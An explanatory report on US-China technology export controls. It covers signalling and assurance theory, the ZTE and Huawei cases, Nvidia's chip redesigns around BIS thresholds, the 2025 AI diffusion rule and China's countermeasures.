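# How Official Statements and Sudden Policy Changes Affect US-China Trust and Bargaining over Technology

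## What each government can withhold, and why promises matter in bargaining

The United States and China are in dispute over who may buy advanced computer chips, the machines and software used to make them, and the minerals that many manufacturers depend on. American companies and their partners in Asia and Europe supply most of the advanced chips and equipment. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Since 2018 Washington has widened its export controls, which forbid selling an item abroad or require a licence to do so. Beijing has responded by controlling mineral exports and pressing Chinese companies not to buy some of the American goods that Washington still allows. Both governments have also withdrawn or suspended some measures within months of announcing them.

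The US government has justified its controls mainly on security grounds. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China: Advanced Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, the controls are meant to keep the American lead in advanced chips and slow China's development of competing capabilities, including military ones. Controls with these aims ought to stay in place whatever China offers in trade talks. But they also give the US leverage, the ability to gain something in a bargain by withholding what the other side needs, and they can win concessions only if the US is willing to lift them. Some former US officials object to combining these two uses and, the Congressional Research Service reports, point out that Washington used to refuse when Chinese negotiators tried to bargain over security controls.

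The trade is large enough that both sides would feel its loss. According to the Congressional Research Service, American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024.

### How Washington imposes a control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A shorter Congressional Research Service briefing, also titled *U.S. Export Controls and China*, describes how the controls work. BIS acts through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of sensitive technologies called the Commerce Control List. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the buyer.

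BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may not send controlled goods without a licence. A listing covers only the named parts of a firm and its named subsidiaries, which leaves room for evasion. For example, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers. BIS can also restrict foreign suppliers. In 2020 it extended its rules to any firm, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Washington can therefore withhold many goods that Americans do not make.

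A licence requirement lets officials allow or block trade without changing the text of a rule. They decide how to treat applications, and may lean towards refusal, lean towards approval or judge case by case.

The quickest instrument is a letter from BIS telling a single company that a particular product now needs a licence, a requirement that binds the company at once. In the spring of 2025 BIS sent such letters to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and to the firms that sell chip-design software. Outsiders learned of the letters largely from the recipients, and the Congressional Research Service relies on a securities filing by Nvidia and a press release by Synopsys, one of the software firms. BIS withdrew the software requirement about five weeks after that press release, once China had agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

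General rules can take effect almost as abruptly. Most US agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments before a rule binds anyone, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from this requirement. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect before it collects comments. Its sweeping rule of October 2022, for example, invited comments on measures it had just imposed, according to the preamble to its October 2023 chip rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS can also delay a rule when it wants to. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that thirteen additions to the Entity List took effect on 17 October 2023, the day BIS announced them, while most of the accompanying chip rules took effect a month later.

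Although the law lets BIS act without notice, companies are not always surprised. Drafting takes time, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the process may alert firms that a control is coming, so Chinese buyers can stockpile equipment and chips beforehand. How much warning companies get varies from case to case.

### What Beijing can withhold

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs a licensing system whose written rules resemble the American ones. MOFCOM announces that a mineral or magnet needs an export licence, sometimes from the day of the announcement, and each exporter must then apply and name the final user. MOFCOM can cause a shortage without refusing any applications, because a foreign factory with a few weeks of stock will run out if the ministry takes longer to process them. When relations improve, it can speed up again without repealing the rules.

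Beijing also has leverage through access to its own market, and much of this pressure is informal. Beijing can instruct customs officials to inspect a product more strictly or not to clear it. A regulator can summon a company's representatives to explain a supposed security flaw or a purchase. Officials can also tell Chinese firms, by telephone or in a meeting, what they would prefer the firms to buy. This last practice is called window guidance, which covers informal and usually unpublished instructions from regulators to companies. The term comes from central banks' unwritten advice to lenders. A Chinese firm that depends on the same regulators for permits has good reason to follow such guidance.

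China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, also applies legal pressure. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has set conditions, some public and some confidential, on foreign chip companies' business in China. Terms from 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors. Such conditions can also require a company to treat Chinese customers the same as others, which is hard to reconcile with an American rule that forbids doing so.

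A government that relies on informal guidance makes its own promises harder to verify. An American letter to one company is also unpublished, but it has definite legal content, and the company can disclose it. Chinese window guidance may have no text at all. Beijing can drop it without a public retreat, but if Beijing promises to do so, Washington has no document to check the promise against and has to infer the policy from press reports and sales figures.

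### The chips in dispute

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists artificial intelligence, communications products, medical devices and weapons among the uses of advanced semiconductors. AI matters most in this dispute because training a large model takes thousands of processors working together for weeks, and serving it to users takes many more. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100, which is several times faster at AI work, in 2022. The Blackwell generation that followed is faster still. After BIS controlled the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China. These kept most of the computing power but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly (400 gigabytes a second for the A800, compared with 600 for the A100). The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS controlled the A800 and H800 as well in 2023, and Nvidia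 then made the H20, a version of the H100 with fast memory but fewer computing cores. The H20 has less raw computing speed than even the A100, so it is better suited to inference, the running of a finished model, than to training. The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, which places it slightly above the H100, far above the H20 and below Blackwell.

### When words carry information

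Much of what the two governments do to each other is talk, which is easy to produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows why a rational listener might ignore it. In the paper's model, state A must decide how much to demand of state B. Only B knows how hard it would fight, and it can announce whatever it likes. If A demanded less whenever B sounded tough, a weak B would sound tough too, and A would learn nothing from the announcement. A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says. Statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, whether true or false, are called "cheap talk".

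Fearon's historical case is the July 1914 crisis. A week before Austria declared war on Serbia, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government would not tolerate military action against the Serbs. The warning was accurate but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that he expected some bluster from St Petersburg.

A costly signal is different because a less determined government might not send it. Expense alone is not enough to make a signal costly in this sense. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front, as when mobilising troops, or tie hands by acting so that the domestic public will punish the leader later for breaking their word. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average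 by tying hands, though this raises the risk of war. He adds that real leaders do sometimes bluff, which the model does not explain. In the technology dispute, spending money on a domestic chip factory sinks costs, and a statute removing the president's power to reimpose a control would tie hands, while a press statement does neither.

Official remarks can still matter. Fearon allows that repeated dealings can support a reputation, which gives a speaker something to lose. In Trager's (2010) model, from *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can arm, seek new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. Once the listener has those additional options, even cheap talk by an adversary can change beliefs about its intentions. The same reasoning seems to apply to chips. If a hostile remark may send a customer to another supplier, the speaker risks something by making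 it, and the customer has some reason to take it seriously.

### Trust and the promise to stop

Trust here means one government's estimate of the chance that the other will do what it has promised. This definition assumes less about motives than the standard one. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), quoted in Wheeler (2008), defines trust as a belief that the other side prefers cooperating to exploiting one's own cooperation. Wheeler finds even that too weak, because he favours the view that trust requires people willing to set their own advantage aside. The estimate is what matters for predicting what Washington or Beijing will do next, and it can be high even without goodwill, since a government may expect its rival to keep a promise simply because breaking it would harm the rival's own interests.

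A promise that others believe for that reason is a credible commitment. Without one, Fearon argues, two governments can miss a bargain that both would prefer to conflict, because each sees that the other would have an incentive to break it afterwards. Scholars disagree about whether mistrustful governments can overcome this problem through words or actions. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concludes that costly signals can reassure, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the opposing view of "offensive realists", who hold that states must always assume the worst about each other.

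The most important promise in this dispute is an assurance, which is a promise to lift a penalty, or not to impose one, if the other side complies. *Arms and Influence* (1966), by Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the study of threats, explains why assurances matter. A threat is meant to give someone a choice, and "one more step and I shoot" offers no choice unless the person will be safe if they stop. Schelling thought assurances were harder to prove when the aim is to make someone act than when it is to make them stay put, because a person who moves back a mile has to wonder whether the other side will demand a second. Export controls are usually the harder case, because the restriction is often already in force and the government that imposed it is promising to lift it.

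Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, reduce the target's decision to two judgments: how likely the other side is to carry out its threat if the target refuses, and how likely it is to leave the target alone if the target complies.

A little algebra shows how the two fit together. Suppose that conceding costs the target C and that the restriction would cost it R. If the target refuses, the restriction comes with probability t, for an expected loss of tR. If it complies, it pays C for certain. The restriction then stays off with probability a, but with probability 1 − a it comes anyway, so the expected loss is C + (1 − a)R. Complying is the cheaper course only if

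C < (t + a − 1)R.

The term in brackets is how much complying reduces the target's chance of suffering the restriction. If R = 10 and t = 0.9, a target that thinks the assurance is 90 percent reliable will give up anything worth less than 8. If it thinks the assurance is only 50 percent reliable, the limit falls to 4. It would then refuse a concession worth 6, even though the threat is just as believable and the restriction would do just as much harm.

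| Chance that the restriction stays off after compliance (a) | Most the target will concede, R = 10, t = 0.9 | With a certain threat, R = 10, t = 1 | With a restriction twice as painful, R = 20, t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Making the threat certain recovers only 1 of the 4 points lost to the weaker assurance. Doubling the pain recovers all 4, but only if the assurance stays at 0.5. If the harsher measure also persuades the target that its opponent intends to hurt it even if it concedes, and a falls to 0.3, the limit is back at 4. When t and a add up to 1 or less, no amount of pain will produce a concession. The calculation omits many factors, such as the target's attitude to risk and the separate decision whether to depend on a foreign supplier at all.

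That drop from 0.5 to 0.3 is essentially what Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more credible also make the promise to hold back less credible. Cebul and colleagues argue that power has the same effect, because a stronger state is more likely to carry out its threat but also more able to make a second demand. Their proposed remedy is a reputation for restraint, which a state earns by keeping its side of bargains and not making further demands.

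They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans. The respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had honoured an earlier island settlement with Vietnam or pressed for more. On a five-point scale, the honoured settlement raised belief in China's assurance by about a third of a point, and Chinese military superiority lowered it by about a fifth. The good record did not weaken China's threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. Military superiority also made them less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but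 does not show that power backfires overall. Because it tested ordinary Americans' responses to a military threat, it also gives little indication of how large such effects would be among officials in Beijing.

The same article distinguishes a reputation for restraint from a reputation for honesty. If a government bluffs constantly in public but keeps every formal agreement it signs, its opponent would be sensible to trust those agreements even while discounting its speeches. A reputation may also belong to a leader rather than to the state, and the article gives President Trump's volatility in foreign policy as a possible example.

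An assurance can fail even when it is made in good faith, and *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) gives several reasons. A government may be making many demands at once, and may punish a target that meets one demand for failing to meet another. The people making the promise may not control everyone who can punish the target. In 2017, for example, Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. A concession may also reveal something that prompts a new demand. Finally, later events can undo a deal. In 2023, Washington agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian money in exchange for five detainees. Iran released them and the money moved to Qatar, but then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again before Iran had used any of the money.

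Pauly's remedies follow from the causes. A government can tie each demand to its own penalty, show that it controls potential spoilers, and disclose what it already knows, so that the target reveals nothing new by conceding. His cases are mostly about nuclear weapons, where the stakes are far higher than in a dispute over chip sales, but export controls seem prone to the problem he describes. A threat is believable when a letter can stop a sale this week, but BIS can use the same power to stop the sale again next month, after the other side has made concessions to get it released. China's window guidance has a corresponding defect.

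How much assurance a bargain needs is less settled. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) finds that threats are widely useful, but that assurances are necessary only where war would result without them. Pauly argues that assurances need not be certain, because targets will gamble on a shakier promise to escape a worse penalty. The inequality partly supports this view, since a larger R raises the limit as long as t + a stays above 1.

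### How trust shows in behaviour

Outsiders can't observe how the two governments judge each other, so they have to infer it from what each government does. When Chinese companies, with Beijing's consent, buy a chip that Washington has just cleared for export, they may be confident that supplies and support will continue. They may also be buying quickly and in bulk because they expect Washington to block sales again, as in the stockpiling that the Congressional Research Service describes. A refusal to buy is just as hard to interpret, because Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in chips as a national policy since 2014 and might turn down a foreign product even if it thought the supply was secure.

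A government that relaxes its own controls exposes itself to exploitation, so doing this may be stronger evidence, depending on the order of events. When both sides release something at the same time, or in instalments small enough to halt, neither has to believe much about the other. A government may also relax a control because its own exporters are losing money, or because the penalty for keeping it has become too severe. In the terms of the inequality, a concession may reflect a large R, and an observer may learn very little about a from it.

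The length of an agreement is the remaining clue to how much the two sides trust each other. A side that expects the other to keep its word has less need for an early expiry date, so a series of short extensions may indicate doubt. But short terms also preserve leverage for the next round and give leaders something to announce at each summit. A long agreement is weak evidence of trust too if either side can leave it without serious consequences, so both its length and the consequences of breaking it matter.

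## From the ZTE reversal to yearly chip rules, 2018 to January 2025

### ZTE: a ban and its removal

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, nearly collapsed in the spring of 2018 because the US Commerce Department stopped American companies from supplying it. The case began as law enforcement. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and misleading investigators. BIS also drew up a seven-year "denial order", which bars a company from any transaction covered by American export rules, but suspended it for as long as ZTE kept to the agreement. ZTE told BIS that it was disciplining the senior employees involved, but according to the Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), it paid full bonuses to employees who had broken the law. BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018.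 The department called this a regulatory action, "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

ZTE bought up to a third of its components from American suppliers (Stanton and Zhao, 2018, *SinoTech*). Its phones used American chips and Google's Android software. On 9 May the company reported that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018).

By then President Xi had already raised the matter with President Trump in a telephone call on 8 May. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, described the call in a memoir published after he and Trump had fallen out. In Bolton's account, as summarised in *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’* (Zheng), Trump said he had told Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to work something out. Xi replied that he would owe Trump a favour, and Trump answered that he was doing it because of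 Xi. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business fast", because "too many jobs in China" had gone (Trump, 2018, *Tweets of May 13, 2018*). Many of Trump's own advisers had not expected the announcement, and departments had not discussed it beforehand, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by WBUR (2018).

Over the next three days American officials gave incompatible explanations. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Trump’s Making Some Confusing Moves Regarding China’s ZTE* recorded that Trump's chief economic adviser described the case as an enforcement issue "divorced from the trade story", and that Ross said the same. Trump then tweeted that the relief reflected "the larger trade deal" and his personal relationship with Xi. Two days later Trump (2018) went further in *Tweets of May 16, 2018*: "Nothing has happened with ZTE except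 as it pertains to the larger trade deal." This contradicted the Commerce Department's assurance a month earlier that the ban had nothing to do with trade.

Beijing had pressed for the change. According to Stanton and Zhao, Reuters reported that China had refused to hold further trade talks until Washington eased the ban. The American chip company Qualcomm needed MOFCOM's approval to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP, and the day after the first tweet, MOFCOM restarted its stalled review of the deal. Chinese negotiators were also reportedly willing to drop tariffs on American farm goods in return for relief.

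The Commerce Department announced the settlement on 7 June. ZTE paid $1 billion to the US Treasury and put $400 million in escrow at an American bank as security for its good behaviour. It replaced its entire board and senior leadership and accepted a team of compliance monitors, chosen by BIS, for ten years. BIS again suspended the denial order, this time for ten years, and lifted the ban on 13 July (Snyder and Goetz, 2018, *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order*). Published totals for the penalty vary because they count different things. The new $1.4 billion came on top of $892 million ZTE had already paid under the 2017 agreement, according to the Commerce Department (2018), so the company paid or put in escrow about $2.3 billion in total. A Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2018) gave $1.7 billion, which covers only civil penalties.

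The terms were severe. Ross continued to deny any link with the trade talks, but Gillison (2018), in *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal*, noted that the deal came days after China reportedly offered to buy more American goods. Ross also kept up the threat to ZTE, telling CNBC, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," in remarks carried by Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

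If the US released ZTE as part of a bargain, it is hard to identify what China gave in return. The US imposed its first large round of tariffs on Chinese goods on 6 July 2018, a week before ZTE's ban ended, and China retaliated the same day. Later that month, Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of NXP because China had not approved it. The US kept its promise to ZTE. BIS lifted the ban after ZTE made the required payment and had not reactivated the order by January 2025. But the promise had seemed uncertain for a time, because the Senate voted in June 2018 to restore the ban and gave up the proposal only in negotiations with the House.

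### Huawei: a listing and a promise of relief

Huawei was larger and more important than ZTE, and its case went differently. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in China and other countries to the Entity List, effective 16 May 2019, days after trade talks broke down. BIS based the listing on a 13-count indictment that included charges of violating American sanctions on Iran. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

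The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also explains how firms get on and off the list. A committee of officials from several departments can add a firm by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A single department can therefore block a removal unless the president overrules it, so an American promise to remove a company is weaker than a threat to add one.

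Within days BIS restored part of the trade through a temporary general licence, which let suppliers maintain existing networks and phones. The licence existed to protect Huawei's customers, many of whom depended on its equipment, including rural American telephone companies. BIS extended it five times, by between six weeks and three months, until 13 August 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Temporary General License*, 2020). Huawei could not plan around such short extensions. On 15 May 2020 BIS announced both the last extension and the rule that cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories using American technology, so the extensions were not a sign of a softer policy.

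Trump had linked Huawei to trade before the listing. In December 2018 he told Reuters that he would intervene in the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, if it would help him get a trade deal. Canada had arrested her at the request of the United States. A week after the listing, he called Huawei "very dangerous" and said in the same appearance that he could imagine including it in a trade deal. The South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump says Huawei could ‘possibly be included’ in deal* noted that his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, had been trying to keep the two subjects separate.

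On 29 June 2019, after meeting Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka, Trump announced that American companies could sell to Huawei again where this posed no major security problem, and that the two sides would leave the broader question of Huawei until the end of the trade talks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump ‘ready to lift US ban’ on selling equipment*. The next day the White House economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, narrowed this, saying that Huawei would stay on the list and that American firms could sell it only general merchandise available around the world. Brown and Lim (2019), in *SinoTech*, also record that Senator Marco Rubio tweeted that the move would destroy the credibility of the administration's warnings about Huawei. China's envoy for the G20, Wang Xiaolong, gave reporters a polite, non-committal response, saying "We will welcome it if they can do what they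 have said," according to CGTN's *Trump* (2019).

They did only a little of it. The Commerce Department began issuing some licences that November. According to Fortune (2020), Bolton alleged that Trump had also offered to drop the criminal prosecutions of Huawei to help secure a "phase one" trade deal. Nobody else has confirmed this, and Lighthizer denied another of Bolton's claims about the same talks. The deal the two governments signed in January 2020 left Huawei on the list and the prosecutions in place.

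### What Beijing could learn from the two cases

The ZTE reversal suggested that security penalties were negotiable, at least if Xi asked Trump in person. *Bolton alleges that Trump helped out China's leader on ZTE*, published in Good Authority, quotes a former Obama official who thought other governments would probably see that they could impose a tariff or close part of a market, then offer to lift the measure in exchange for gentler treatment in an American legal case. On this view, the episode both lowered the credibility of American law and gave Beijing a reason to acquire measures of its own to bargain with.

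The Huawei case was less encouraging for Beijing. Trump offered relief several times, but his officials narrowed it or it never arrived. A Chinese negotiator who had concluded from ZTE that a president's word was enough would have had to revise that estimate by the summer of 2020. Together, the two cases show Beijing that *a*, the chance in the earlier inequality that a restriction stays off after a concession, depends heavily on who makes the promise and on whether the departments beneath that person agree. The ZTE case also fits the Commerce Department's more innocent account, in which a company broke a settlement, paid a very large fine and went back to work, but Trump's tweets made that account difficult to believe.

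Chinese leaders and scientists spoke more openly about the lesson on supply. On 28 May 2018, with ZTE's fate still undecided, Xi urged leading scientists to make breakthroughs where China faced bottlenecks. Yuan Gangming, an economist at Tsinghua University, told the South China Morning Post (*Xi Jinping urges China to go all in on scientific self-reliance*) that the case showed how a cooperative relationship "can flip and become a big blow". He added that self-reliance was not the whole answer, because countries advance in high technology by working with others. Later that year, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences cited the ZTE ban in a speech to senior legislators as proof that China needed core technologies under its own control, according to DigiChina's *China’s Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI’s Core* (2018). Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, compared building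 applications on someone else's technology to planting vegetables in someone else's garden. After the Huawei listing, Xi spoke of a new "Long March", the Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported.

None of this proves the bans caused the policy. Axios' *U.S. smackdown of ZTE proves Xi’s point* (2018) observed within days of the order that the ban strengthened a case Xi had been making for two years. Tan's phrase for the technologies China must master dates to at least 2006, and a 2016 national strategy described others' control of key technologies as a problem.

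The bans probably did more to change the minds of Chinese companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, studied a series of 2018 articles on "chokepoint" technologies in a Chinese government newspaper and found that many Chinese firms, including state-owned ones, preferred foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. These firms had little commercial reason to follow Beijing's advice until Washington showed that foreign supply could stop overnight. CSET's *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire* argued in 2019 that the listings had created a consensus for self-reliance in an industry that had taken it up reluctantly. The business magazine Caixin called the ZTE ban, which it put at 88 days, a wake-up call. But the industry could not yet supply itself. Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China’s Chip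 Industry* (2018) judged SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to be at least five to ten years behind its foreign rivals.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

President Biden took office in January 2021, kept Huawei on the list and stopped offering concessions on security controls in trade deals. His administration also explained its policy at greater length, most fully in a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, on 16 September 2022. Washington had long used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that approach was out of date and that the US "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

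Under the old standard, if China moved up a generation, the US could sell it better chips and still be two generations ahead. The new standard doesn't define a sufficient lead, because any lead could be larger. Sullivan also said that year's sanctions on Russia had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that export controls could therefore be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries as well as a way of preventing harm. A reader in Beijing could reasonably have wondered whether China would be next.

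The speech came between two actions that fitted it closely. On 26 August the government had told Nvidia by letter that exporting its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia now required a licence, "effective immediately", according to the company filing reproduced in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The stated reason was the risk of military use. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, according to the text in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, so Nvidia knew from the start roughly which chips would need a licence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) noted that BIS rarely used such letters. Nvidia expected to lose up to $400 million in sales,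 according to Fortune (2022), and AMD, its main American rival, also reported new restrictions.

On 7 October BIS turned the letters into a much broader general rule. It controlled advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, and it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the measures as "targeted updates". Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) called the rule long-awaited, so specialists had expected it. Sullivan had promised industry a chance to give its views "at the right time", but Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explained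 that every provision was in force by 21 October, before the comment period closed on 12 December.

Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a former Pentagon official, concluded that the US was now trying to strangle large parts of China's technology industry. Lamb (2022), an early reply from the Chinese side, was shriller but reached a similar verdict. The opinion article, published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, attacked the new National Security Strategy for its "Cold War mentality". CGTN disclaimed the article's views, and Lamb is an Oxford graduate rather than a Chinese official, so the article shows little more than which arguments the broadcaster was willing to carry.

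### The reassurances of 2023

Administration officials spent much of the following year insisting that the controls were narrow. Their slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. American policy analysts had used the phrase years earlier, and Sullivan adopted it in October 2022, days after the chip rule.

Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, gave the most direct reassurance in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 20 April 2023. She denied that Washington's security measures were meant to gain an economic advantage or stifle China's modernisation, and warned that separating the two economies would be disastrous for both. She also said the US would not compromise on security, even if that hurt its economy. A week later, at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan rejected the Chinese charge of a "technology blockade" and described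 the measures as tailored to a narrow slice of technology.

These statements can all be true. A government might want the largest possible lead in chips for military reasons and have no wish to make China poorer. But the same chips train both commercial and military AI systems, so an outsider who sees only the restriction cannot tell which motive produced it. Yellen's words were also what game theorists call cheap talk, and an administration that did want to hold back China's economy would have had good reason to say the same.

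The administration also opened a channel for explaining its rules. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, she and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, set up an "export control enforcement information exchange". Officials held the first meeting at China's Ministry of Commerce on 29 August. Raimondo presented the exchange as a way to reduce misunderstanding of American policy and stressed that she was not negotiating over national security. A separate working group on commercial issues was to meet twice a year.

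The exchange could make the rules clearer but not more stable, and it offered China nothing in return for changing its behaviour. On the day of the first meeting, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made with a more advanced process than the October 2022 rule was meant to allow. Many Chinese commentators took the launch as a deliberate answer to Raimondo. Huawei never confirmed this, but the phone showed that a company on the Entity List had found a way to get an advanced chip. Raimondo told Congress in September that the news had upset her and that she had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

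### Thresholds and redesigned chips

Under the October 2022 rule, BIS controlled a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second when exchanging data with neighbouring chips. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

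Because the rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them under the second limit. The A800, which Nvidia announced in November 2022, matched the A100's performance score. The H800 scored nearly 16,000, more than three times as much as the A100.

BIS closed the opening on 17 October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so that a score of 4,800 points was enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. To stop Nvidia from splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones, BIS also added a test of "performance density", which divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. Sellers had to notify BIS before selling less powerful chips in an intermediate band, which began at 2,400 points, or at 1,600 points for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20,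 fell just below the band, with a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Rule | Main test for AI chips | What Nvidia could still sell to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Performance of 4,800 and link speed of 600 gigabytes a second | A800 (4,992 and 400); H800 (about 15,800 and 400) |
| October 2023 | Performance of 4,800, or a lower score with high density | H20 (2,368, density about 2.9) |
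| December 2024 | Same tests, plus a control on fast memory sold separately | H20, with its memory attached |

Nvidia broke no rule in any of this. A published threshold encourages companies to design chips up to it, and officials resented it when Nvidia did. On 2 December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that enabled Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, but not the most powerful ones. The H20 went on sale in 2024 and was still legal to sell to China when she left office thirteen months after the warning.

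Taken literally, the warning meant that the H20 would be banned, but the Biden administration never banned it. Sceptics who dismissed the warning might still have underestimated how unhappy officials were with chips of this kind. The threat also made the published rule less useful to Chinese buyers, because a product could meet every numerical limit in it and still be at risk of a ban.

The timetable was not fully reliable either. BIS had given a month's notice for most of the new chip controls, but six days into that month, on 23 October 2023, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its main AI chips applied immediately.

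On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately and to 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. AI processors need this memory, which stacks chips to supply data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of it. The rule surprised few people in the industry. Reuters had reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's memory in anticipation of such controls.

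Six weeks later, on 13 January 2025, BIS issued the "AI diffusion" rule, the most ambitious of the series. Officials were by then worried about chips reaching China through other countries and about Chinese firms using data centres abroad. They were also unsure how many of the best chips should go to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to become centres of AI. BIS therefore set terms for the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred, and all other countries received quotas. The standard national allowance to the end of 2027 was 790 million points of performance, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could build more. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), which applied to the most powerful unpublished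 models.

BIS issued the rule one week before Biden left office, without a formal proposal, and gave companies 120 days to comment and prepare. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule, which ran to more than 200 pages, in secret. MOFCOM called it another example of the US stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls. Such a broad rule depended on the next administration being willing to enforce it, and that administration abandoned it before companies had to comply.

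### China's responses

Beijing's replies became faster and harsher over the same period.

| American or allied step | Chinese step |
| --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022: chip and equipment rule | 12 December 2022: complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| First half of 2023: Japan and the Netherlands announce equipment controls | 21 May 2023: ban on memory from the US company Micron in critical infrastructure; 3 July: export licences for gallium and germanium, from 1 August |
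| 17 October 2023: revised chip rule | 20 October 2023: export licences for several kinds of graphite, from 1 December |
| 2 December 2024: memory and equipment rule | 3 December 2024: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |

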